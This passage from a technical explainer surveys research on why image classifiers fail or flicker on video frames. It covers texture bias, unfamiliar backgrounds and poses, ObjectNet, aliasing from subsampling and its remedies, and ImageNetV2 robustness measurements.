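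In the full experiment, people and four ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2015 sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 broad categories. People saw each picture for only 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. This made the comparison with the networks fairer. The table leaves out the substantial share of answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

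| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without using outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of most objects. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

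The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures, not the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network, but training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. The network trained on repainted pictures also withstood almost every kind of distortion better than the standard one, except blur, which is common in video.

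### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Classifiers can also use the background as a cue. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with labels from Clarifai, the company whose broader categories Piekniewski had pointed to. The top labels for cows on an alpine pasture included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, they included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. A second picture of cows by the sea got "mammal". These examples are hand-picked, so Beery and colleagues also ran a large-scale measurement of the effect of a new place.

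Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. These are useful for testing classifiers because no photographer chooses the view and the background at each site hardly changes. The data came from 20 sites in the American Southwest and covered 15 kinds of animal. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3 on 13,553 pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites in the same region.

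| Share of pictures labelled wrongly | Familiar sites | New sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping more than halved the errors at both kinds of site, so many of the errors came from the background farther from the animal or from the animal's small size in the picture. But even with cropping, the network made more than twice as many errors at new sites. A crop still includes some vegetation behind the animal, and the sites also differ in lighting and camera type. The mix of species was similar overall, so label shift probably doesn't explain the difference.

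The cameras took bursts of up to five pictures, about one per second. Even when Beery and colleagues counted a burst as correct if the network got any one of its pictures right, the network got 28.7% of bursts wrong at new sites, compared with 14.9% at familiar ones. A few extra frames of the same scene therefore don't make up for an unfamiliar place. Like camera traps, street cameras each have a nearly fixed background, so a classifier fine-tuned on footage from one street may do much worse on the next.

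Moving a classifier to a different region is harder still, because the species can be new as well as the backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, say that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically". They propose finding the animals with a general detector, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers were still studying the problem in January 2026, when *WildIng* (2026) used the pictures from the American Southwest and others from the African savanna to test how well a model trained in one region works in another.

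### An elephant in the living room

Another way to separate an object from its usual surroundings is to paste it somewhere it doesn't belong. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, placed it at various positions in a picture of a living room, and ran a strong object detector on the results. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant "chair". Adding the elephant also changed how the detector handled other objects in the room. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it labelled a chair as a couch.

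To see how common such changes are, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels. They compared the detector's boxes for the original objects with those it had drawn before the object was added. At 20.6% of the positions, the old and new boxes with the same label overlapped by less than half on average. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered an original one. When it covered none of them, the figure was still 4.5%, so an object in one part of a picture can affect the detector's output for another part.

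A test with another detector, YOLOv3, shows how the surroundings can affect a label. The detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference, but when the researchers also blacked out the parts of the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The label therefore depended on pixels both next to the cat and well away from it. An image classifier averages its feature maps over the whole picture, so it is probably even more susceptible to the surroundings.

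Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the pasted objects' unnaturally sharp edges may explain some of the errors. Errors don't require strange combinations of objects, since copying an object to another place in its own picture also caused them. In one case, a cow's foot near a television was labeled a "remote".

### Unusual viewpoints

Photographs can't easily show how much viewpoint matters, because the background and lighting usually change along with it. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, solved this problem with computer graphics. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a cab and a traffic light, each of which has an ImageNet class. They could then turn and move an object against a plain background that gave no clues, while keeping everything else the same.

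Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.2% of the artificial pictures that showed objects in ordinary views, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet pictures, so the artificial look did not seem to be a problem in itself. With the objects at random angles, positions and distances, the network classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object. It did far better in a separate test on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side.

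The wrong answers were also varied. The 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7, and the median object received 240. Unusual angles can therefore lead a classifier to give one vehicle hundreds of different wrong labels, which fits the occasional absurd label in street footage better than a fixed confusion between two similar classes would.

In another test, Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that the network classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9 for tilting it sideways and 10 for turning it left or right. Many of the starting poses were probably already borderline, so the network may tolerate larger changes to a bus seen squarely from the front. Still, tilting a hand-held camera by a few degrees tilts everything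 in the frame.

The 3.09% measures accuracy on random poses, many of which would rarely or never occur on a street, so it is not an estimate of accuracy there. But some unusual poses do occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues found such photographs that the network misclassified, and reproduced the poses with their 3D models.

Different networks failed on the same poses. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of a sample of pictures that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, though it gave the same wrong label for only 27.7%. Both were trained on the same photographs, which contain few unusual poses. Adding such poses to the training data mostly helped with the objects used in training. An AlexNet trained on random views of the 30 objects misclassified 6.7% of new views of them, down from 99.7%, but it still misclassified 89.2% of views of seven other objects of the same kinds.

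### ObjectNet and the dispute over cropping

ObjectNet uses real photographs to test classifiers on varied viewpoints and settings. Barbu and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, a phone app assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation as a box on the screen, and the person posed the object to match. The team received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 people and kept 50,000 after checking them by hand.

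ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018 on the overlapping classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap didn't close.

According to Barbu and colleagues, the random rooms, rotations and camera angles explain most of the drop. The gap in ResNet-152's accuracy between the best and worst condition was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, so some gap would appear even if the conditions had no effect. Each class has about 160 pictures, or about 40 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, chance alone could put the best and worst of four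 rooms up to about 15 points apart, and the best and worst of three camera angles about 10 points apart. Ranking the conditions this way doesn't affect the overall drop, but it leaves each condition's contribution quite uncertain.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the test mixed up recognising an object with choosing which object to name. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, but ObjectNet's often show several, so a network that can recognise the labelled object may still fail by naming another. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the 113 shared classes and ran six networks on the cropped pictures.

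Cropping raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the published results, leaving roughly 25 to 35 points of the original drop. The gain was 20 to 30 points over Borji's own results on the whole pictures. Those results were lower than the published ones, possibly because he classified each picture only once instead of combining the results for several altered copies. Among his examples, bananas gained the most from cropping, going from 26.9% to 70.3%. But Borji concluded that a large gap would remain even if cropping added 25 points to the best published result.

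The original paper partly answers Borji's objection. It reports that the objects are mostly in the middle of the picture, other things rarely cover them, and many of the backgrounds aren't very cluttered. The drop was also about the same for top-5 accuracy, which allows a network four extra guesses for other objects in the picture. Borji replies that all five guesses may name things in the picture and still miss the label. In a preliminary test, seven people shown the whole pictures named the objects with about 95% accuracy, although Borji found many objects that he considered hard even for people.

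Cropping removes clutter, but it also makes the object larger and removes the background, which can lower accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) tested recent models on tight crops of objects in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell by 33.5% for EVA-02 and 32.3% for DINOv3, two strong vision models, and by notably less for language models that accept pictures. Wider crops, which kept as much of the surroundings as possible without including another labelled object, recovered about 10%. Some of the loss on tight crops may come from small secondary objects that the usual test ignores, but the recovery suggests that recent models still benefit from context.

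On ObjectNet, the benefits of cropping outweigh this loss. A later revision of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which tests networks trained on much larger photo collections, also reports a solid improvement with Borji's boxes.

Accuracy on cropped pictures is better evidence of whether a network can recognise an object in an unusual position, while accuracy on whole pictures is closer to a classifier's accuracy on entire video frames, where nobody has drawn a box around the object first.

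### Which differences matter most for video?

The experiments so far change one or two things at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes to the difference between photographs and video. Kalogeiton, Ferrari and Schmid (2015), in *Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection*, compared several differences. They trained detectors on either PASCAL VOC photographs or frames from YouTube videos, with the same ten classes and the same number of examples. Each detector did better on the kind of picture it was trained on. The researchers then made the two training sets more alike, one step at a time, and measured how the gap between the detectors changed.

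The table shows the results for R-CNN, an early detector that runs an ImageNet-trained network on parts of a picture. The gaps are in points of mean average precision.

| Training sets after each step | Lead of photo-trained detector on photographs | Lead of video-trained detector on video |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes in both sets | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Photographs blurred to match the video | 6.3 | 8.4 |
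| Similar kinds of view in both sets | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Only about half of the examples in the video set were distinct, compared with 97% in the photograph set. The sets also differed in content. For example, the photographs included horses jumping over hurdles, while the video had more horses running free in the countryside. In the last step, Kalogeiton and colleagues kept only examples with a close match in the other set, judged by viewpoint, posture and other features of the object.

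The last column is the relevant one for someone who wants to run a photo-trained network on video. Blurring the training photographs didn't help on video. The gap between the two detectors closed only when both training sets contained similar views, mostly because the video-trained detector got worse after losing views that also occurred in the test footage. So the photo-trained detector did worse mainly because its training photographs lacked some views common in video. More varied photographs might supply those views, which may be part of why CLIP did so well on video frames.

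Blur may still matter more than the table suggests, because the gap between the two detectors doesn't change if blur makes frames harder for both equally. Repeating the study with photographs and videos from the ImageNet competition gave broadly similar results, with final gaps below 1.5 points in both directions.

Kalogeiton and colleagues found that objects filled 26% of the photographs and 25% of the YouTube video frames on average, and that the edge of the frame cut off about a third of the objects in both. But the people who filmed these videos were mostly pointing the camera at a subject, such as a pet or a horse. Footage from a camera carried down a street, with no such subject, probably contains more small and partial objects than either set.

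## Why can two nearly identical frames get different labels?

Unfamiliar views and backgrounds can explain why a classifier gets a whole scene wrong, but not why its label flickers between neighbouring frames, which have practically the same view and background. Often the second frame is little more than the first one moved by a pixel, yet even that can change a convolutional network's label. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain why this happens even though the network applies the same filters everywhere and then averages each feature map over the whole picture, which would seem to make an object's exact position irrelevant.

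### How skipping positions breaks the argument

Suppose a filter detects wheels, and let $r(x)$ be its response at position $x$ along one row of the picture. If the picture moves $\delta$ pixels to the right, the response moves with it and becomes $r(x-\delta)$. The total over all positions stays the same, because it contains the same numbers in different places:

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

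A network that computed every layer at every position would give the same output wherever the object was in the picture, apart from effects at the edges. This property is called translation invariance.

Most networks, however, subsample to save computation. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when a part is exactly at the centre of the patch it covers. Suppose its response is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and the network keeps only the even positions. A wheel centred on position 4 then gives a total of 1. When the car moves one pixel, the response moves to position 5, which the network discards, and the total drops to 0. After another pixel it is 1 again, so the network's evidence for a wheel switches on and off as the car drives past.

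A less precise detector avoids this. If it responds with 1 at the centre and ½ on either side, a wheel at position 4 still gives a total of 1, since positions 3 and 5 are discarded. A wheel at position 5 gives ½ at position 4 and ½ at position 6, which also add up to 1.

The on-off behaviour of the first detector is an example of aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its detail. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films when the camera takes too few frames per second to follow the spokes.

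### The sampling condition

Subsampling does no harm if one can reconstruct the discarded responses from those that remain. Azulay and Weiss call such a response shiftable. In symbols, if the network keeps the positions $x_i$, there must be a fixed curve $B$ such that

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

for every position $x$. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

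where $K$ is the same number wherever the object is. The total over the kept positions is therefore a fixed fraction of the full total, and the full total doesn't change when the picture moves. (Shiftability is sufficient but not necessary. The broader detector above doesn't quite meet the condition, yet its totals agree.)

The Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem specifies when this reconstruction is possible. The sampling frequency must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A network that keeps one position in every $s$ has a sampling frequency of $1/s$ per pixel, so the condition is

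$$f_{\max} \le \frac{1}{2s}$$

For $s = 2$, the response must not contain any pattern that repeats more often than every 4 pixels. The exact-centre detector badly violates this because a single sharp spike contains high frequencies.

The subsampling factors of successive layers multiply. In Inception-ResNet-v2, which has 134 layers, the total factor is 60. To be shiftable, its final responses could contain no pattern that repeats more often than every 120 pixels, in a picture only 299 pixels wide. Without shiftability, exact invariance is guaranteed only when the picture moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, so that the responses land on kept positions again. This is true of $1/60^2$, or one in 3,600 translations, though the label may also stay the same under the others.

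Azulay and Weiss tested whether sensitivity to small shifts increases with depth by training extra classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for classifiers that used early layers, and the rate rose for those that used deeper layers.

### Moving a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss measured the problem on six trained networks, three from Keras and three from PyTorch, another free programming library. They showed each network 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each in two versions that a person couldn't tell apart, and counted how often the top label differed. There were four protocols for making the two versions:

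- They cut a random square out of the picture, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the picture.
- They left the small picture in place and made it one pixel larger.

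The table shows how often the label changed in the first two protocols, for the networks with published figures:

| Network | Moved crop | Small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

Under the harshest protocols, the rate approached 30%. Every picture received the same shift, whereas an attacker would have searched for one that fooled the network.

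Even a 6% chance of a label change per one-pixel shift leads to frequent changes in video. If a camera pans by one pixel per frame at 30 frames per second, the label changes about 1.8 times a second on average. At 14%, the rate for the Keras version of ResNet-50, it would change about four times a second. Piekniewski used a ResNet-50 from the same library, so aliasing may have caused some of the label changes in his videos.

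### Why random cropping doesn't cure it

During training, these networks receive randomly placed crops of each photograph, so they are as likely to see a picture as the same picture moved by one pixel. According to Azulay and Weiss, this teaches them to ignore the shift only in pictures similar to those they were trained on. Training rewards correct labels on the training photographs, and a network can produce those without learning to ignore shifts in other kinds of picture.

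ImageNet's photographs show their subjects in a narrow range of positions and sizes. Almost all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. A network can learn to tolerate small movements of a large, centred face and still be sensitive to movements of a small dog in a corner.

Azulay and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways. First, they varied the size of the picture on the larger background. When it nearly filled the input, as in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When it was about 100 pixels across, the rate was about 30% for the newer networks. Second, because the artificial background might have caused this effect, they used ordinary crops and measured how typical each picture was. They did this by comparing ResNet-50's internal values for the picture with those for its ten closest matches in the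 training set. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though the networks had been trained with random cropping.

Distribution shift therefore makes flicker worse. A street frame full of small, off-centre objects is unlike most ImageNet images, so a network trained on ImageNet has had few examples from which to learn stable predictions for such frames.

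### Are more accurate networks less stable?

Azulay and Weiss found that the older, less accurate VGG-16 was more stable than the newer Keras networks. Its final feature maps were blurrier, while the newer networks' sharper maps could vanish after a small shift. In their study of YouTube frames, Gu and colleagues instead found that more accurate networks were more stable, both when the picture moved slightly and from one video frame to the next.

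Gu and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Azulay and Weiss to the test protocol. Azulay and Weiss often placed a shrunken picture on a larger background, which is a big change from training. Gu and colleagues moved the crop within the original picture, which left no empty space to fill, and all their networks had been trained on similar frames. They also point out that Azulay and Weiss found greater stability when the embedded picture was close to its normal size.

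The protocol can't be the whole explanation, because the Keras ResNet-50 was also less stable than VGG-16 on ordinary crops (14% versus 5%). In PyTorch, the two were about equally stable on these crops. A difference that appears in only one library's versions is weak evidence of a trend, and six networks are too few to establish one.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, makes a broader comparison on ImageNet crops. He measured consistency, the share of pictures that get the same label at two different shifts. It was 78.2% for AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of the pictures correctly, and 89.8% for ResNet-101, which classified 77.4% correctly. This supports Gu and colleagues, with one exception. VGG-16 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-34 but more consistent (88.5% against 87.6%), so a network's design matters as well as its accuracy.

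Better networks are generally more stable on pictures like those in training. It is less clear whether this holds for street footage. A shrunken picture on a black background is artificial, but it resembles street footage in that the object is much smaller than in the training pictures.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes the detail that the coarser grid can't represent. Zhang added this step to existing networks. He illustrates the problem with max pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch. For the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the larger value in each successive pair is 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one position, every pair contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the total doubles from 2 to 4.

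Zhang's version computes the larger value in every overlapping pair, blurs the result, and then subsamples. This gives ½, 1, ½, 1 before the shift and ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾ after it, for a total of 3 both times.

The strongest blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, removing about a fifth of the disagreements. It also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring discards information. Switching instead to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. Blurring adds little computation. In a test on small images, the largest filter slowed a VGG network by 12%.

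Zhang also tested the blurred networks on artificial clips, in which a photograph gradually changes from frame to frame. An ordinary ResNet-50 changed its label between consecutive frames 7.9% of the time. Blurring reduced this to 6.9%, so most of the label changes had causes that blurring didn't remove. In clips where the picture moved sideways, blurring reduced the rate from 4.9% to 3.8%, but in clips where only the brightness changed, the rate rose slightly, from 3.0% to 3.2%.

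When Azulay and Weiss tried Zhang's networks on shrunken pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels. They attribute this to the ReLU steps, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In their example, a spike in one of seven positions becomes 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 after blurring, and subsampling by two leaves 0, 4, 4, 0. If the spike starts one position further left, subsampling leaves 1, 6, 1, 0. The blur has kept the total at 8 in both cases. But if the next step discards everything below 5, nothing remains of the first version, while the second keeps its 6. Whether this happens depends on the thresholds the network has learned, so blurring alone can't guarantee invariance.

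Networks don't learn suitable blurs, either. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filters on CIFAR-10, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, because the training objective doesn't reward consistency. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) proposes a filter that adjusts how much it blurs each part of the picture to preserve more useful detail.

### Designs with a guarantee

The surest way to prevent aliasing is to avoid subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant, even for image sizes not used in training, and its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as a similar network with subsampling. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Zhang estimates that avoiding subsampling in a VGG network multiplies the computation by 4 in the second group of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

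*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a network that still subsamples but chooses which positions to keep based on the image. In the wheel example, it would keep the odd positions when the responses there are stronger. This gives perfect consistency for whole-pixel shifts, but a real camera also moves by fractions of a pixel.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the guarantee to fractional shifts by replacing ReLU, whose sharp corner can create arbitrarily fine detail, with polynomials. A polynomial raises frequencies by at most a known factor (squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency), so a designer can filter out the new detail.

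These guarantees apply to cyclic shifts, where the pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. When a camera turns, one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested such realistic shifts by moving a crop within a larger picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the whole object stayed visible:

| Network | Accuracy | Label changes after a random one-pixel shift | Label changes after at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts |
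|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Alias-free network | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 is a large vision transformer trained on pictures without labels. OpenCLIP assigns labels by a different method, so its accuracy isn't quite comparable. The alias-free design was by far the most stable, even without its guarantee, but it was 9 points less accurate than DINOv2.

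Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that works with any trained network. A program gives every 140-by-140 crop of a 224-by-224 picture a score, using a fixed formula, and classifies only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop is usually still in the picture and still wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it survives every shift of up to one pixel is

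$$\left(\frac{85-2}{85+2}\right)^2 \approx 0.91$$

where 85 is the number of possible crop positions in each direction. In practice the label often stays the same even when the crop changes. With this method, some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 1.2% of the pictures, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

The method depends on the two pictures being identical where they overlap. Consecutive frames from a real camera also differ in noise, compression and lighting, and any of these could change which crop is selected. The experiments moved still photographs, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain on video.

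### Do vision transformers have the same fault?

A vision transformer typically cuts a picture into patches 16 pixels wide. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is equivalent to a convolution that keeps only every 16th position. Moving the picture by one pixel changes the content of every patch. Most vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, which makes the output depend on location by design.

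Michaeli and Soudry started from XCiT-Small, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. Its label stayed the same after 91.4% of random cyclic shifts. Their alias-free version raised this to 99.5% with almost the same accuracy (81.8%, compared with 82.0%). The ordinary version labelled 70.9% of pictures correctly at every shift of up to six pixels, while theirs labelled 81.3% correctly. But their version took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary one on the same machine, which may be why such designs remain rare. In tests with more realistic shifts, a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy of all the networks they compared when a crop moved by whole pixels, but it did better than the ordinary XCiT and two other transformers when the image shifted by fractions of a pixel.

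The position of the patch grid still affects more recent encoders, the networks that turn a picture into internal values for other programs to use. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) studied DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on tasks that require an answer for every pixel, such as marking the road and the cars in a street scene. Averaging the results for four grid positions raised DINOv3's score on street scenes modestly, from 52.9 to 53.5, and took about four times the computing time. In *What DINO saw* (2026), shifting the picture cyclically lowered DINOv2's score on a similar task only from 0.762 to 0.760. But average scores can hide instability, because pixels that become wrong after the shift cancel out others that become right.

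Models that answer questions about pictures are also sensitive to small shifts. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, moved pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, again cyclically. This changed 8% of the answers from GPT-4o and 7% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial models released in 2024. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. For models of this kind, answers that stayed the same under small changes were also much more likely to be correct, so instability was a useful warning sign.

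### Close calls between two classes

Aliasing changes the scores, but the label only flips if the change is large enough to put another class ahead. Let $m = s_1 - s_2$ be the margin between the two highest scores. By the softmax formula,

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{m}$$

If "cab" has a share of 0.42 and "traffic light" 0.38, the margin between their scores is only 0.10. With shares of 0.90 and 0.05, it is 2.89. A disturbance that raises the score for "traffic light" by 0.5 relative to "cab" changes the first label but not the second. Small margins are likely in street footage, where one frame often shows several objects, each with its own class.

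Some of the label changes in these experiments must be close calls of this kind. To try to rule out that all of them were, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, the average change was 4 percentage points on crops and 8.6 on small pictures. But these averages include pictures whose labels stayed the same, so we can't tell from them whether the labels that flipped had narrow margins. In the example above, a 4-point drop for "cab" is enough to flip the label to "traffic light" if "traffic light" gains those 4 points.

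In some cases, shifting a picture by one or two pixels greatly changes a model's output. Azulay and Weiss found pictures where the probability of the correct class fell sharply after a one-pixel shift. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya asked a model whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and its answer changed from "yes" to "no" when they moved the picture by two pixels. The probabilities varied widely across shifts rather than staying near 0.5.

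A network with wide margins can also keep the same label when its internal values are unstable. Shifman and Weiss used each network's internal values to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For DINOv2, at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the closest match in 37.6% of cases, although the label changed in only 6.6%. The first figure probably exaggerates the instability, because two pictures can be almost equally close matches. This may partly explain why accurate networks flicker less. If their margins are wider, the same internal disturbance flips fewer labels.

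When a model writes its answer word by word, each word depends on the earlier ones, so a small disturbance can have a delayed effect. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that slight changes in exposure can alter even frontier models' final answers. In one example, a model's two responses began identically, until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task". The two responses ended up predicting different actions.

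## Does training on more varied data remove the errors?

Better sampling can reduce flicker, but it can't supply views that the training photographs lack. More varied training data might supply them. To find out, we have to tell whether a network that does better on unfamiliar pictures copes better with change or has just become better at classifying all pictures.

### A second test set for ImageNet

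An experiment that tried to avoid any distribution shift provided a way to separate the two. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure used for the original. They took photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as ImageNet's and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who said it showed the object is its selection frequency. The researchers then picked ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the selection frequencies of ImageNet's validation pictures.

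Accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, for example, went from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance explains only about one point in either direction. (The drop is smaller, at 5 to 8 points, when a picture can have several correct labels, as in the comparison with people.)

One suspect was the heavy reuse of the old test set. Researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on it, so some of their progress might have been specific to those 50,000 pictures. If so, newer networks should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, and the ranking hardly changed. For the networks tested, the new accuracy is close to

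$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent. This doesn't rule out that reuse inflated every network's old score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but they consider a difference between the pictures the likelier cause.

To see how much the choice of pictures matters, they made two more versions of the test set from the same candidates, using pictures that more workers had selected:

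| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points. Selection frequency can't fully explain accuracy, because ImageNet's own pictures average 0.71, slightly lower than the matched version. But the table shows that a benchmark score depends strongly on how much people agree about the pictures in it. People don't screen the frames of a street video this way before a classifier has to label them.

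Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the scores fall near a line. Suppose each network has a skill $s$ and each picture a difficulty $\tau$, and the network gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy is

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

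For example, if two networks have skills of 1.5 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the stronger network's accuracy from 86% to 76% and the weaker one's from 64% to 50%. The stronger network stays ahead and loses less accuracy, as in the experiment. They present this as an illustration, not as an established explanation.

### Height above the line

A network's height above the line shows whether it copes better with change than we would expect from its ImageNet accuracy. This is effective robustness again, now calculated from accuracy on the new pictures instead of worst-frame accuracy, and ImageNet accuracy instead of anchor accuracy.

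Suppose one network scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$, so its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Another scores 70% and 63%. For this one the line predicts 57.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.5 points. The second network copes better with the change, although someone who only needs labels for the new pictures should still choose the first. (A straight line predicts a negative score for any network below about 18%, so Taori and colleagues rescale the accuracies before fitting theirs. The results differ somewhat, especially for very accurate networks.)

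"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, most of them artificial distortions of ImageNet pictures. Seven were natural shifts, and four of these came from the two video collections, with anchor frames and worst frames counted separately. The other three were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

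Of the 204 networks, 86 had a design or training method meant to make them more robust. These methods helped little on the natural shifts, except that adversarially trained networks flickered less. Effective robustness to artificial distortions was also a poor guide to effective robustness on the new pictures in ImageNetV2, with a correlation of only 0.24. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

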